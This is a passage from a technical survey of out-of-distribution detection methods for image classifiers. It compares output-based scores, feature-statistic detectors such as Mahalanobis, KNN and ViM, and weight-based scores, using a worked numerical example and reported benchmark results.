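This ranks inputs in the same order as LogitGap with all classes included, so the theorem compares two scores that have become nearly identical. It gives no reason to prefer LogitGap to MSP as people normally use it.

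Liang and colleagues tested LogitGap on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. With ImageNet as the familiar data, LogitGap averaged an AUROC of 79.2% over three sets of unfamiliar images, against 77.2% for the CLIP version of MSP, 77.0% for the maximum logit and 74.8% for energy. On a CIFAR-10 network, AUROC differed little, at 90.6% for LogitGap, 90.3% for GEN and 89.8% for MSP. FPR95 differed more, at 34.9% for LogitGap, 41.0% for GEN and 37.2% for MSP. Energy, GEN and the maximum logit all had a higher AUROC than LogitGap on handwritten digits.

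### All the scores on the worked example

The table applies each score to the small classifier, with γ = 0.1 for GEN and all three classes included.

| Score | Familiar (2, 2, 1, 1) | Unfamiliar (5, 0, 0, 0) | Effect of adding c to every logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.665 | 0.987 | None |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 5 | Rises by c |
| Energy | 4.41 | 5.01 | Rises by c |
| Negative entropy | −0.83 | −0.08 | None |
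| GEN | −2.48 | −1.86 | None |
| GradNorm | 3.98 | 6.53 | None |
| LogitGap | 1.5 | 5 | None |

All seven scores rank the pair wrongly. The unfamiliar input has a higher top logit and more peaked logits, so a score that increases with either will be higher for it. The feature norm alone would rank the pair correctly, at 6 for the familiar input and 5 for the unfamiliar one, but GradNorm multiplies these norms by distances from uniform of 0.66 and 1.31, which reverses the order.

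### Why output scores should work

The case for output scores, as Liu and colleagues make it for GEN, has three premises.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the true class has probability 1, and several other common losses behave similarly, so training pushes a network towards confident predictions on its training data. New inputs close to that data should then also get confident predictions. This depends on how the network is trained, though. Mixup, for instance, trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels, so the network learns to make less confident predictions on some of its training inputs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without Mixup. With Mixup, average AUROC fell from 93.4% to 87.8% for MSP, from 94.4% to 86.6% for the maximum logit and from 94.5% to 83.5% for energy.

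The weakest premise is that classifiers are less certain about unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary training includes no such inputs, so it does nothing to make the premise true. The premise is based on observing how networks tend to behave, and the worked example shows that it does not always hold.

Liu and colleagues argue from neural collapse, a pattern researchers have found late in training, that features add little beyond the logits. In neural collapse, the features of each class cluster tightly around the class mean, the class means spread out symmetrically, and the rows of W line up with the class means. If this described the features completely, knowing the logits would be almost as good as knowing the features.

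But neural collapse describes training data, and an unfamiliar input may not follow it. A last layer with 2,048 features and a thousand classes has at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit. The small classifier has one such direction. The features (3, 1, 2, 0) give the same logits, 4, 2 and 3, as the familiar input (2, 2, 1, 1), so any score computed only from the logits is the same for both.

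The amount of collapse also varies between networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured the misalignment between the last-layer weights and the class means, where zero means full alignment. It was between 0.03 and 0.13 for convolutional networks trained from scratch, and between 0.85 and 1.27 for fine-tuned vision transformers. The claim that features add little is much harder to defend for those transformers.

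### Results on six ImageNet classifiers

Liu and colleagues compared the older output scores and GEN on three convolutional networks (BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D) and three transformers (DeiT, Swin and ViT), all trained on ImageNet-1K. Each figure is the average AUROC over four sets of unfamiliar images: OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, whose images are especially hard for ImageNet classifiers.

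| Score | BiT | RepVGG | ResNet-50-D | DeiT | Swin | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 81.6 |
| Maximum logit | 78.4 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 94.6 | 81.9 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 87.8 | 94.9 | 80.1 |
| Negative entropy | 78.6 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 89.6 | 91.9 | 83.1 |
| GradNorm | 73.4 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 32.1 | 41.7 | 90.3 | 55.8 |
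| GEN | 80.0 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 91.5 | 94.3 | 85.7 |

GEN has the highest average and comes first on five of the six networks. Liu and colleagues write that it has the best AUROC on every architecture, but energy and the maximum logit both do slightly better on ViT. They also write that GEN leads by at least 3.5 points on average, but Shannon entropy is only 2.7 points behind. Much of GEN's advantage over MSP therefore comes from using more than one probability, and the rest comes from its exponent and its limit of 100 classes.

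Energy beats MSP on three networks and loses on the other three, by nearly seven points on ResNet-50-D and DeiT. The algebra in the energy paper's argument against MSP is correct, but the argument depends on the level of the logits being a reliable signal, which it evidently is not on some networks.

GradNorm's results vary most. On Swin its average AUROC is 41.68%, worse than guessing, because GradNorm multiplies the distance from uniform by the feature norm, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar images on that model. When Liu and colleagues tested the two factors separately on Swin, the distance from uniform averaged 89.1% and the feature norm averaged 13.4%. On the iNaturalist photographs the feature norm scored 4.05%, which means that a random unfamiliar image had a larger feature norm than a random familiar one about 96% of the time.

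On BiT, the feature norm tends to be larger for in-distribution inputs, as GradNorm assumes, so multiplying it by the output factor can help. GradNorm reached 83.1% on Textures with BiT, above either factor alone, and had the lowest average FPR95 of the output scores. It also did better with the BiT weights supplied by Huang and colleagues than with the official ones (90.5% against 86.1% on iNaturalist), even though the supplied weights classify ImageNet less accurately. Anyone using GradNorm should first check that the feature norm is also larger for in-distribution inputs on their own network, which requires some out-of-distribution images.

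### Does feature magnitude help at scale?

Wang and colleagues view magnitude more favourably. They call the maximum logit, energy and GradNorm "magnitude-aware" because larger features can raise these scores, and they recommend the maximum logit and energy as the most reliable across small and large tests. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of bird species, they found that familiar images had larger features than unfamiliar ones.

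Their large-scale tests used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet or on birds, and kept new classes separate from changes in appearance.

| Score | New classes | Changed appearance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.7 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Maximum logit | 80.7 | 77.9 | 79.3 |
| Energy | 80.7 | 78.1 | 79.4 |

The advantage over MSP comes entirely from images of known classes whose appearance has changed, such as corrupted photographs and artistic renditions. On new classes, the usual target of OOD detection, the three scores perform about equally. A user who wants the classifier to keep labelling a slightly blurred photograph of a dog may prefer MSP because it flags fewer such images. Wang and colleagues measure this trade-off by counting an accepted image as a success if its label is right and a rejected OOD image as a success if its label would have been wrong. MSP scores slightly higher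 on this measure, at 0.661 against 0.658 for the maximum logit and 0.655 for energy.

In a wider set of large-scale tests, the maximum logit on an ordinarily trained network averaged 82.7%, while outlier exposure averaged about 79% with Places images as its training outliers. Outlier exposure had come close to a perfect score on the CIFAR-10 tests, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training outliers that resembled the test outliers.

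Larger features do not always produce larger logits. On Swin, unfamiliar images have larger features than familiar ones, the reverse of the usual pattern, yet energy and the maximum logit still reach about 88%. A logit depends on both the size of the features and how well they align with a class's weights, so on Swin the better alignment of familiar images must more than offset their smaller features.

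### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that being uncertain which known label fits an input is different from the input being unfamiliar. If they are right, no output score can fix the problem. They tested both familiar inputs whose label is uncertain and unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels with confidence.

Classifiers can be uncertain about familiar images, such as the many ImageNet pictures that show objects from more than one class and so have several correct labels. These pictures had output scores indicating much less certainty than other familiar images did, and Li and colleagues found that the scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar images. On the "striped" category of the Textures dataset, every output score Li and colleagues tried performed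 about as well as guessing. MSP, the maximum logit, energy and entropy had an average FPR95 of more than 60% across 14 models trained on ImageNet.

A similar test on text is less convincing. The language model was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its FPR95 was above 95% on examples from SNLI, a different dataset, but SNLI uses the same three labels. The model may well have been able to classify them correctly, so accepting them is not clearly a mistake.

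One reply is that an uncertain prediction is still worth flagging because it is more likely to be wrong. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that GEN and MSP were among the best of 22 scores at catching misclassified familiar inputs. This is a good reason to use the scores, but catching those errors is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs, so the objection partly holds. The reply also doesn't address unfamiliar images that get confident labels.

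Another reply is that the maximum logit and energy do not measure uncertainty between labels. An image that shows both a dog and a ball can have two high logits, which lower MSP but leave the maximum logit high. Uncertainty between two labels also has relatively little effect on GEN. These scores should therefore help with images that have several correct labels. In line with this, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that energy and the maximum logit most consistently performed best on near-OOD images for convolutional networks. However, Li and colleagues include both scores in their criticism, and neither can separate an unfamiliar image from a familiar one when both produce the same features.

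Li and colleagues argue that the same objection applies to detectors that measure distances between features instead of uncertainty. A feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are, which is not the same as whether the input is unfamiliar. Besides the overlap between the features of cats and dogs, they note that only some directions in feature space separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and that the other, irrelevant directions add noise to the distance. When they kept only the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis detector improved by more than ten points on average. However, finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for one set of new classes made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

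Larger models reduce the problem slowly. The biggest one that Li and colleagues tested was a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with this model, a linear classifier trained to separate images of new classes from familiar ones had an error of over 5%. Real detectors did worse, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features.

Li and colleagues want detectors that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. When they apply Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), whose numerator describes how likely the input would be among outliers. Computing that numerator requires an assumption about what the outliers look like, so a detector built without outliers has to rely on a substitute, such as low confidence or unusual features. Their objection shows that these substitutes fail in predictable cases and that a better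 formula cannot recover information the network never learned. The substitutes can still be useful, since GEN ranks a familiar image above an unfamiliar one about 86% of the time on average across the six ImageNet classifiers.

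## Scores built from statistics of the training features

All seven output scores rank the unfamiliar input (5, 0, 0, 0) above the familiar input (2, 2, 1, 1). A detector that also knows what the training features look like can correct this. Suppose the training images of each class have these average features, called class means:

- A = (2.2, 1.9, 0.9, 1.0)
- B = (0.5, 0.5, 2, 2)
- C = (0.5, 2, 2, 0.5)

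The familiar input is close to A's mean, and the unfamiliar input is far from all three.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this idea into a detector. Its user first runs the training set through the classifier and computes the mean of each class, where N_c is the number of training images with label c:

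μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i: y_i = c} z_i

The user then computes a covariance matrix V, which records how features vary around the mean of their own class. All classes share one matrix:

V = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i: y_i = c} (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ

For a new input, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and takes the smallest one, with a minus sign so that familiar inputs score higher:

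d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

S(x) = −min_c d_c(z)

If V is the identity matrix, d_c is the ordinary squared distance.

| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (2, 2, 1, 1) | 0.06 | 6.50 | 3.50 |
| Unfamiliar (5, 0, 0, 0) | 13.26 | 28.50 | 28.50 |

The scores are −0.06 and −13.26, so the detector ranks the pair correctly. With a different V, a deviation counts for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. For example, the first feature contributes 7.84 of the 13.26. If its variance were 4 instead of 1, it would contribute 1.96 and the total would drop to 7.38.

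The score models the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that applying Bayes' rule to such distributions gives a softmax classifier with linear logits. They infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier might also be Gaussian. To support this, they show that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

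This is weak support for a detector. Other distributions also produce linear logits, so linear logits don't show that the features are Gaussian. Under the Gaussian model, the logits are linear because the term zᵀV⁻¹z is the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule. That term helps determine how far an input is from all the classes at once, which matters for detection but doesn't affect classification accuracy.

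Computing the class means requires labels, but detection may not depend much on the classes. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a "marginal" score that ignores the classes and fits a single Gaussian to all the training features. It detected OOD inputs about as well as the original Mahalanobis score.

### The relative version

The relative Mahalanobis score, RMDS, subtracts that single-Gaussian distance, d_0, from the distance to each class:

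S(x) = −min_c [d_c(z) − d_0(z)]

It stores a second mean and covariance matrix and still needs labels. The subtraction is meant to help with near-OOD inputs by removing variation that all classes share, such as differences in image style.

The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. In the small example, if the classes are equally large, d_0 is 0.76 for the familiar input and 14.66 for the unfamiliar one. The RMDS scores are then 0.70 and 1.40, which ranks the pair wrongly. The three class means lie in a plane, and 6.46 of the unfamiliar input's squared distance comes from its offset from that plane. Both d_A and d_0 include this 6.46, so the subtraction cancels it.

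The subtraction often helps on real networks. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), RMDS raised the AUROC of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 55.4% to 77.0% on near-OOD inputs and from 74.3% to 86.4% on far-OOD inputs. On the transformer ViT-B/16, it added only one point on near-OOD inputs and nothing on far-OOD ones. The ResNet may benefit more because many of its feature directions, as Li and colleagues argue, do not help separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and the subtraction removes some of the noise from those directions.

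### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the Gaussian assumption on the training features of SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. If feature vectors followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, almost all of them would have nearly the same length (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). The actual lengths varied much more, both within and between classes.

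The assumption of a shared covariance also fit poorly. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departed from the shared one, with zero meaning perfect agreement. The departure was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for a ViT-B/16 trained with augreg, a mix of augmentation and regularisation. The Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 on the NINCO images was 58.2% for SwinV2-B and 31.3% for the ViT, although the ViT was the less accurate classifier.

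On SwinV2-B, the detector treated inputs with short feature vectors as familiar even when they were not. The small example has a milder form of this problem. Shrinking the unfamiliar input from (5, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0) reduces its distance from 13.26 to 6.86, although it still activates only one feature. Single-colour images tend to produce short feature vectors, which helps explain why the detector can miss even a plain black image.

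Mahalanobis++, or MDS++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖₂

It stores the same quantities as the original and needs the same labels. Both versions of the unfamiliar input are now (1, 0, 0, 0). If A's mean is also scaled to length one and the covariance stays the identity, each version's squared distance from that mean is 0.63, compared with 0.006 for the familiar input.

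Across 44 ImageNet models, normalisation reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, with improvements in 41 models. Two of the other three were augreg transformers, whose feature lengths were already close to those expected under a Gaussian. Normalisation also helped RMDS, but less, reducing its average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%. Another test used 17 sets of simple synthetic images and counted an FPR95 of at least 10% as a failure. The original detector failed on 10 sets with SwinV2-B and 14 with a CLIP-pretrained ViT, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none.

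### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector stores the training features, usually scaled to length one, and measures the distance from a new input's features to the k-th closest stored feature. It needs no labels and makes no assumption about how the features are distributed overall.

KNN has an advantage over the Mahalanobis distance when a class has several clusters. Suppose a class has one feature, and half its training images have the value −3 and half have 3. The mean is 0 and the variance is 9. An input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, although no training image is near it. The training images have a distance of 1. KNN gives the input at 0 a distance of 3 and the training images a distance of 0.

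KNN relies on distances, which are less reliably informative when there are many features. Yang and colleagues attribute its failures on some networks to "hubness", where a few stored points are the nearest neighbours of many inputs, including unfamiliar ones. In Müller and Hein's tests, KNN had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, worse than even the original Mahalanobis score.

### Using training data to interpret the output

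KL Matching, which compares probabilities instead of features and needs labels, scores a new prediction p by its KL divergence from the closest class's typical probabilities, t_c:

S(x) = −min_c KL(p ‖ t_c)

KL Matching assumes that each class has a characteristic pattern of confusion with other classes. Consider the dog that the classifier splits evenly between two breeds. If the typical prediction for one of those breeds is (0.60, 0.39, 0.01), the dog's divergence from it is only 0.03. The unfamiliar input with logits (3, 0, 0) has a divergence of 0.35, so KL Matching, unlike MSP, ranks the two inputs correctly.

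Predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML) uses the training features to estimate how far the classifier's probabilities can be trusted. For each possible label, it estimates how probable the last layer would make that label if it were refitted with the new input added to the training set under that label. Refitting would hardly change the prediction for an input whose features resemble many training examples, but it could make almost any label likely if the features are unusual.

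The detector stores a correlation matrix M of the training features and needs no labels. It computes

κ = h/(1 + h), where h = zᵀM⁻¹z

regret = log Σ_c p_c / (p_c + p_c^κ (1 − p_c))

and uses the negative regret as its score. Each term in the sum is the estimated probability of one label after refitting. When κ is zero, refitting changes nothing, the terms add up to one and the regret is zero. For a two-class prediction of (0.9, 0.1), a κ of 0.9 raises the regret to 0.32. An unusual input can therefore get a low score despite a confident prediction. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, pNML does not assume Gaussian classes, but M still reduces the shape of the training features to their second-order statistics.

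### The residual and ViM

The Residual score assumes that training features lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the full feature space. The user finds the directions in which the training features vary most, called the principal subspace, and stores them. The score is the length of z^⊥, the part of the features outside that subspace, with a minus sign:

S(x) = −‖z^⊥‖

Computing the distance from the principal subspace requires no labels. In the small example, this subspace is the plane through the three class means, if the classes are equally large and each has the identity covariance. The familiar input lies 0.10 from the plane and the unfamiliar input lies 2.54 from it, and these are the distances that cancelled in RMDS.

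ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, turns the residual into an extra logit, as if the classifier had one more class for unfamiliar inputs. The extra logit is α‖z^⊥‖, where α puts it on the same scale as the largest real logits in the training set. The softmax then gives the extra class the probability

p_virtual = exp(α‖z^⊥‖) / (Σ_k exp(f_k) + exp(α‖z^⊥‖))

The logarithm of its odds is

log[p_virtual / (1 − p_virtual)] = α‖z^⊥‖ − log Σ_k exp(f_k)

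This is the negative of the ViM score given earlier, so both forms rank inputs identically. With α = 3, the familiar input scores 4.41 − 0.31 = 4.10 and the unfamiliar one scores 5.01 − 7.63 = −2.62. The familiar input correctly scores higher for any α above about 0.25.

The energy and the residual also complement each other on real images. When Liu and colleagues tested them on the network BiT, the residual had an AUROC of 97.7% on Textures but only 76.9% on iNaturalist photographs, while energy had 81.1% and 84.5%, respectively. ViM beat both on each set, with 98.9% and 89.4%.

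The table averages their results over the same six ImageNet networks and four sets of unfamiliar images used to compare the output scores. It also includes GEN, the output score with the highest AUROC in that comparison, for reference.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | 85.7 | 54.5 |
| KL Matching | 85.1 | 55.1 |
| pNML | 87.0 | 45.4 |
| Residual | 87.4 | 53.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.0 | 50.5 |
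| ViM | 90.5 | 44.3 |

ViM detects near-OOD images less well than far-OOD ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that, with ResNet-50, its AUROC is 92.7% on far-OOD images but 72.1% on near-OOD ones, where the simple MSP baseline reaches 76.0%. An image from a new class similar to the training classes may well activate the same main directions as the training images, leaving little residual to detect.

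### CORE's class-by-class residual

ViM uses one subspace for all classes and measures only the length of the residual. Yang and colleagues instead use its direction, and compare it with the typical direction for the predicted class. Their detector, CORE, divides the features into a part parallel to the predicted class's row of W, which I will call w, and a perpendicular residual:

r = z − (zᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

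For each class c, the method averages the residuals of the labelled training images and scales the average to length one, giving a direction m_c. It then measures the cosine between a new input's residual and the direction for the input's predicted class. It standardises this cosine and the energy score, using their means and standard deviations on familiar data, and adds the two standardised values.

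In the small example, the classifier predicts A for both inputs, and A's row is (1, 1, 0, 0). The familiar input's residual is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the unfamiliar input's is (2.5, −2.5, 0, 0). The residual of A's mean is (0.15, −0.15, 0.9, 1.0), and its cosine is 0.99 with the familiar input's residual and 0.16 with the unfamiliar input's. CORE assumes that residuals within a class point in a similar direction, but assumes nothing about their length.

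The residual can affect every logit except the predicted class's, although Yang and colleagues describe it as the part of the features that the classifier discards. The familiar input's residual, for instance, produces all of B's logit of 2, and so affects the energy score as well. The two signals can also be statistically related even though the underlying parts are perpendicular, and they had correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 in the cases Yang and colleagues plotted. Yang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the signals fail approximately independently because the parts are perpendicular.

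Over five pairings of network and training set, CORE's combined score had an average AUROC of 84.9%, against 83.6% for Mahalanobis++ and 80.6% for energy. The cosine alone beat energy on all three ImageNet networks but lost to it on both CIFAR-100 networks. CORE does worse when the familiar and unfamiliar classes are very similar. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, it scored 77.4%, below the 79.2% of energy alone.

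### Bounding-box monitors

A bounding-box monitor records the range of each feature instead of its mean and covariance. The original version splits each class into clusters and stores the minimum and maximum of every feature in each cluster. The monitor accepts an input if its features fall inside any box of its predicted class. The method requires class labels and assumes that a modest number of boxes can cover the training features without enclosing much empty space.

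A pass/fail test can't rank inputs, so Yahiaoui and colleagues introduced two graded scores, one that counts how many features fall outside the best-fitting box and one that adds up how far outside they fall. Suppose a box for class A allows 1.5 to 3.5 for the first feature, 1 to 3 for the second, and 0.5 to 1.5 for each of the other two. The familiar input fits inside this box, while the unfamiliar input falls outside all four ranges, giving a count of 4 and a total distance of 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.5.

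The full method, BBAS, scales the features to length one and monitors earlier layers. For each channel of a convolutional layer, it records the smallest and largest activation and the fraction of image positions where the channel is active. On CIFAR-100, adding the last three of these layers raised far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.1%. Earlier layers respond to simple visual patterns, which similar classes tend to share.

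Another version computes the anomaly score for every class and averages these scores, weighting each by the classifier's probability for that class. This helped most on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, it raised the counting score's AUROC from 75.5% to 78.6% on near-OOD images and from 91.8% to 95.1% on far-OOD images. With ViT-B/16, it reached a near-OOD AUROC of 82.3%, compared with 80.1% for RMDS. Some of this gain may come from the weighted average bringing the classifier's uncertainty into the score.

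### What each detector stores

These figures are for a network with 2,048 features and a thousand classes, trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | What it stores | Approximate size | Labels? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, MDS++ | Class means, one covariance matrix | 6 million numbers | Yes | Gaussian classes of the same shape |
| RMDS | The same, plus an overall mean and covariance | 10 million | Yes | The same, plus one Gaussian for all the data |
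| KNN | All training features | 2.6 billion | No | Familiar inputs have close neighbours |
| KL Matching | A typical probability vector per class | 1 million | Yes | Typical confusions in each class |
| pNML | One correlation matrix | 4 million | No | Second-order statistics show which features are unusual |
| Residual, ViM | The principal subspace; ViM also stores α | Up to 4 million | No | Features lie near a flat subspace |
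| CORE | One direction per class, four scaling numbers | 2 million | Yes | Similar residual directions within a class |
| Bounding boxes | Two limits per feature and cluster | Up to 150 million | Yes | Boxes fit the clusters closely |

The bounding-box figure assumes 36 clusters per class, following the BBAS rule that the number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images. The figure leaves out the earlier layers. KNN can use a sample of the training set, though this may reduce its accuracy.

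### Why the Mahalanobis results conflict

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reports that the Mahalanobis detector did very badly on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with an average FPR95 of 87.43%, against 66.95% for MSP. Yet Liu and colleagues found it to be one of the stronger methods on the related ResNet-50-D, with an FPR95 of 56.38%, and results in later tests vary just as widely.

| Test | Network | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR95 |
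|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet-50, 75.1% accuracy | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | 55.5 | 87.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50-D, 80.5% accuracy | OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O | 88.1 | 56.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Eight sets, including all those above | 63.6 | 83.6 |
| Müller and Hein | ResNet-50, 80.9% accuracy | Five OpenOOD sets | – | 49.5 |
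| Müller and Hein | ResNet-50, contrastive training, 78.7% accuracy | The same five sets | – | 95.5 |

The number of classes cannot be the main reason, because Liu and colleagues also used ImageNet's thousand classes. Sun and colleagues blame it, arguing that fitting a Gaussian to each class is harder when there are a thousand.

The choice of test images explains part of the difference. Half of Sun and colleagues' test sets, SUN and Places, show scenery, and the detector's AUROC on them was about 42%. This is worse than guessing, and means the detector usually rated scenery as more familiar than ImageNet's own test images. Its AUROC on Textures was 85.0%. Test images don't explain all of the difference, because both comparisons include iNaturalist, where the AUROC was 52.7% on Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50 but 85.8% on BiT and 98.7% on Swin in Liu and colleagues' tests. The effect of a test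 set also depends on the network. When Sun and colleagues switched to MobileNet, the AUROC rose to 86.3% on SUN and fell to 33.1% on Textures.

The detector's performance depends on the network, even on the same test images. Yahiaoui and colleagues report a far-OOD AUROC of 74.3% for ResNet-50 and 92.6% for ViT-B/16. Knowing the architecture is not enough to predict performance, because training also matters. Müller and Hein tested two differently trained ResNet-50 models on the same images, and the models' FPR95 differed by 46 percentage points, more than the gap between the two original results.

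Normalising the features removes much of this difference. It reduced the FPR95 of the contrastively trained model from 95.5% to 44.5%. Contrastive training typically compares features after scaling them to length one, so it may not control their original lengths well. On the other ResNet-50, normalisation raised the average FPR95 from 49.5% to 52.0%, although it helped on NINCO. In Yang and colleagues' test, it raised AUROC from 63.6% to 82.5%. That test used only about 1% of the training images, but using all of them improved Mahalanobis++ by less than two points, so the small sample was not its main limitation.

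The choice of layers probably contributed too. Sun and colleagues say the Mahalanobis method requires a separate binary classifier, which suggests they used Lee and colleagues' full version, which weights distances from several layers and shifts the input pixels as ODIN does. Liu and colleagues used only the features just before the last layer.

In Lee and colleagues' test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, adding the other layers reduced FPR95 from 45.5% to 8.6%, and adding the pixel shift reduced it to 3.6%. The improvement did not carry over to Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison, where the multi-layer version had a far-OOD AUROC of 73.9% on CIFAR-10, against 89.7% for the single-layer version, and was also worse on near-OOD images for all four training sets. The most likely explanation for the 87.43% is therefore that the network's features were unsuitable,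 and that scenery in the test and perhaps the extra layers made the result worse.

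## Detectors that read the last-layer weights

Computing means, covariances and bounding boxes requires a pass over the training images. The last-layer weights W also come from training, but they are already part of the model. For a network with 2,048 features and a thousand classes, W holds about two million numbers, as many as the class means. If each row of W pointed in the same direction as its class's average features, a detector could compare an input's features with the rows of W instead of stored class means.

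Most detectors built on W also use something from the training set. DICE, the decision-boundary distance and the neural-collapse score each need one vector, the average μ of all training features, which can be computed without labels. CADRef needs the mean feature vector of every class. Only Anti-coherence uses nothing beyond W and the input's features.

### Can weight rows stand in for class means?

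We can expect this because of neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather tightly around their mean. Each row w_c of W lines up with the centred mean μ_c − μ, not μ_c itself. The centred means become equally long, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1), the widest equal spacing possible for K classes. The classifier then comes to choose the class with the nearest mean. The collapse is most complete when training continues after the classifier stops making errors on its training images.

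Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, combine the clustering with the alignment. For a training image of class c,

z − μ → λ_c w_c, where λ_c = ‖μ_c − μ‖ / ‖w_c‖

So even under complete collapse, W cannot fully replace the class means. Each row gives only the direction of a class mean from μ, and recovering the mean itself also requires μ and λ_c, which both come from the training features.

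The rows also contain a part that the training loss does not determine. Adding the same vector v to every row adds vᵀz to every logit, which changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks this shared part but may not remove it completely. In the small classifier, if the classes are the same size, the cosines between the rows and the centred class means are 0.78, 0.59 and 0.59. After subtracting the average row from each row, the cosines rise to 0.96, 0.99 and 0.98.

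Networks collapse to different degrees. Liu and Qin report that collapse is incomplete in both of their main test networks, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and that classes cluster less tightly on ImageNet. The trend was already visible halfway through training a CIFAR-10 network, when familiar images lay closer to their weight rows than images of house numbers did. The premise looks weakest for fine-tuned vision transformers, where Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found much worse alignment than in convolutional networks.

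### The neural-collapse score

Liu and Qin's detector, NCI, starts from the angle between the centred features and the row of the predicted class c:

pScore(x) = cos(w_c, z − μ) · ‖w_c‖ = w_cᵀ(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

The factor ‖w_c‖ makes the test more lenient for classes with longer rows, which tend to have larger decision regions. NCI then adds α‖z‖₁, a small multiple of the feature norm, because collapse should push the features of in-distribution inputs away from the origin. Liu and Qin choose α using random-noise images as substitute outliers.

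In the small example, μ is (1.07, 1.47, 1.63, 1.17), and pScore is 1.17 for the familiar input and 0.53 for the unfamiliar one. A version without centring, which needs only W, gives 1.26 and 1.00, so it also ranks the two inputs correctly, but by a smaller margin.

One of Liu and Qin's comparisons tests how far the ImageNet ResNet-50 has collapsed. Under complete collapse, familiar features would lie very close to μ + λ_c w_c, so the distance to that point should make a good score. Its average AUROC over five sets of unfamiliar images was only 75.2%, against 83.3% for the plain cosine and 84.4% for pScore. So on this network, the direction of the rows is a usable approximation of where familiar features lie, but their rescaled length is not. Including the feature norm, which needs no training data, raised pScore's result to 88.6% but made no difference on CIFAR-10.

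pScore also worked on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, the kind of model whose weights should align badly. Its AUROC was 87.2% on SSB-hard and 93.2% on NINCO, against 81.5% and 90.0% for KNN, which stores the training features themselves. This would be surprising if the score really depended on neural collapse, but a little algebra suggests that it does not. The numerator w_cᵀ(z − μ) equals the predicted class's logit minus a constant for that class. The score is therefore a shifted logit divided by the distance from μ, and it can work whenever familiar images have higher logits for their distance, whether or not the rows match the class means. By the same reasoning, good results for NCI are weak evidence that they do match.

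A cleaner test would keep the cosine but replace the weight rows with class means, which is roughly what an existing detector called CTM does. *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) describes CTM as taking the largest cosine between an input's features and any class mean. In the small example, CTM gives 1.00 for the familiar input and 0.69 for the unfamiliar one, while the cosine with A's weight row gives 0.89 and 0.71. The row separates the inputs less well because it has zeros for the third and fourth features, although A's training images activate both at about 1. A classifier needs only the information that distinguishes its classes, so W can leave out much of what a class normally looks like.

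### Distance to the decision boundary

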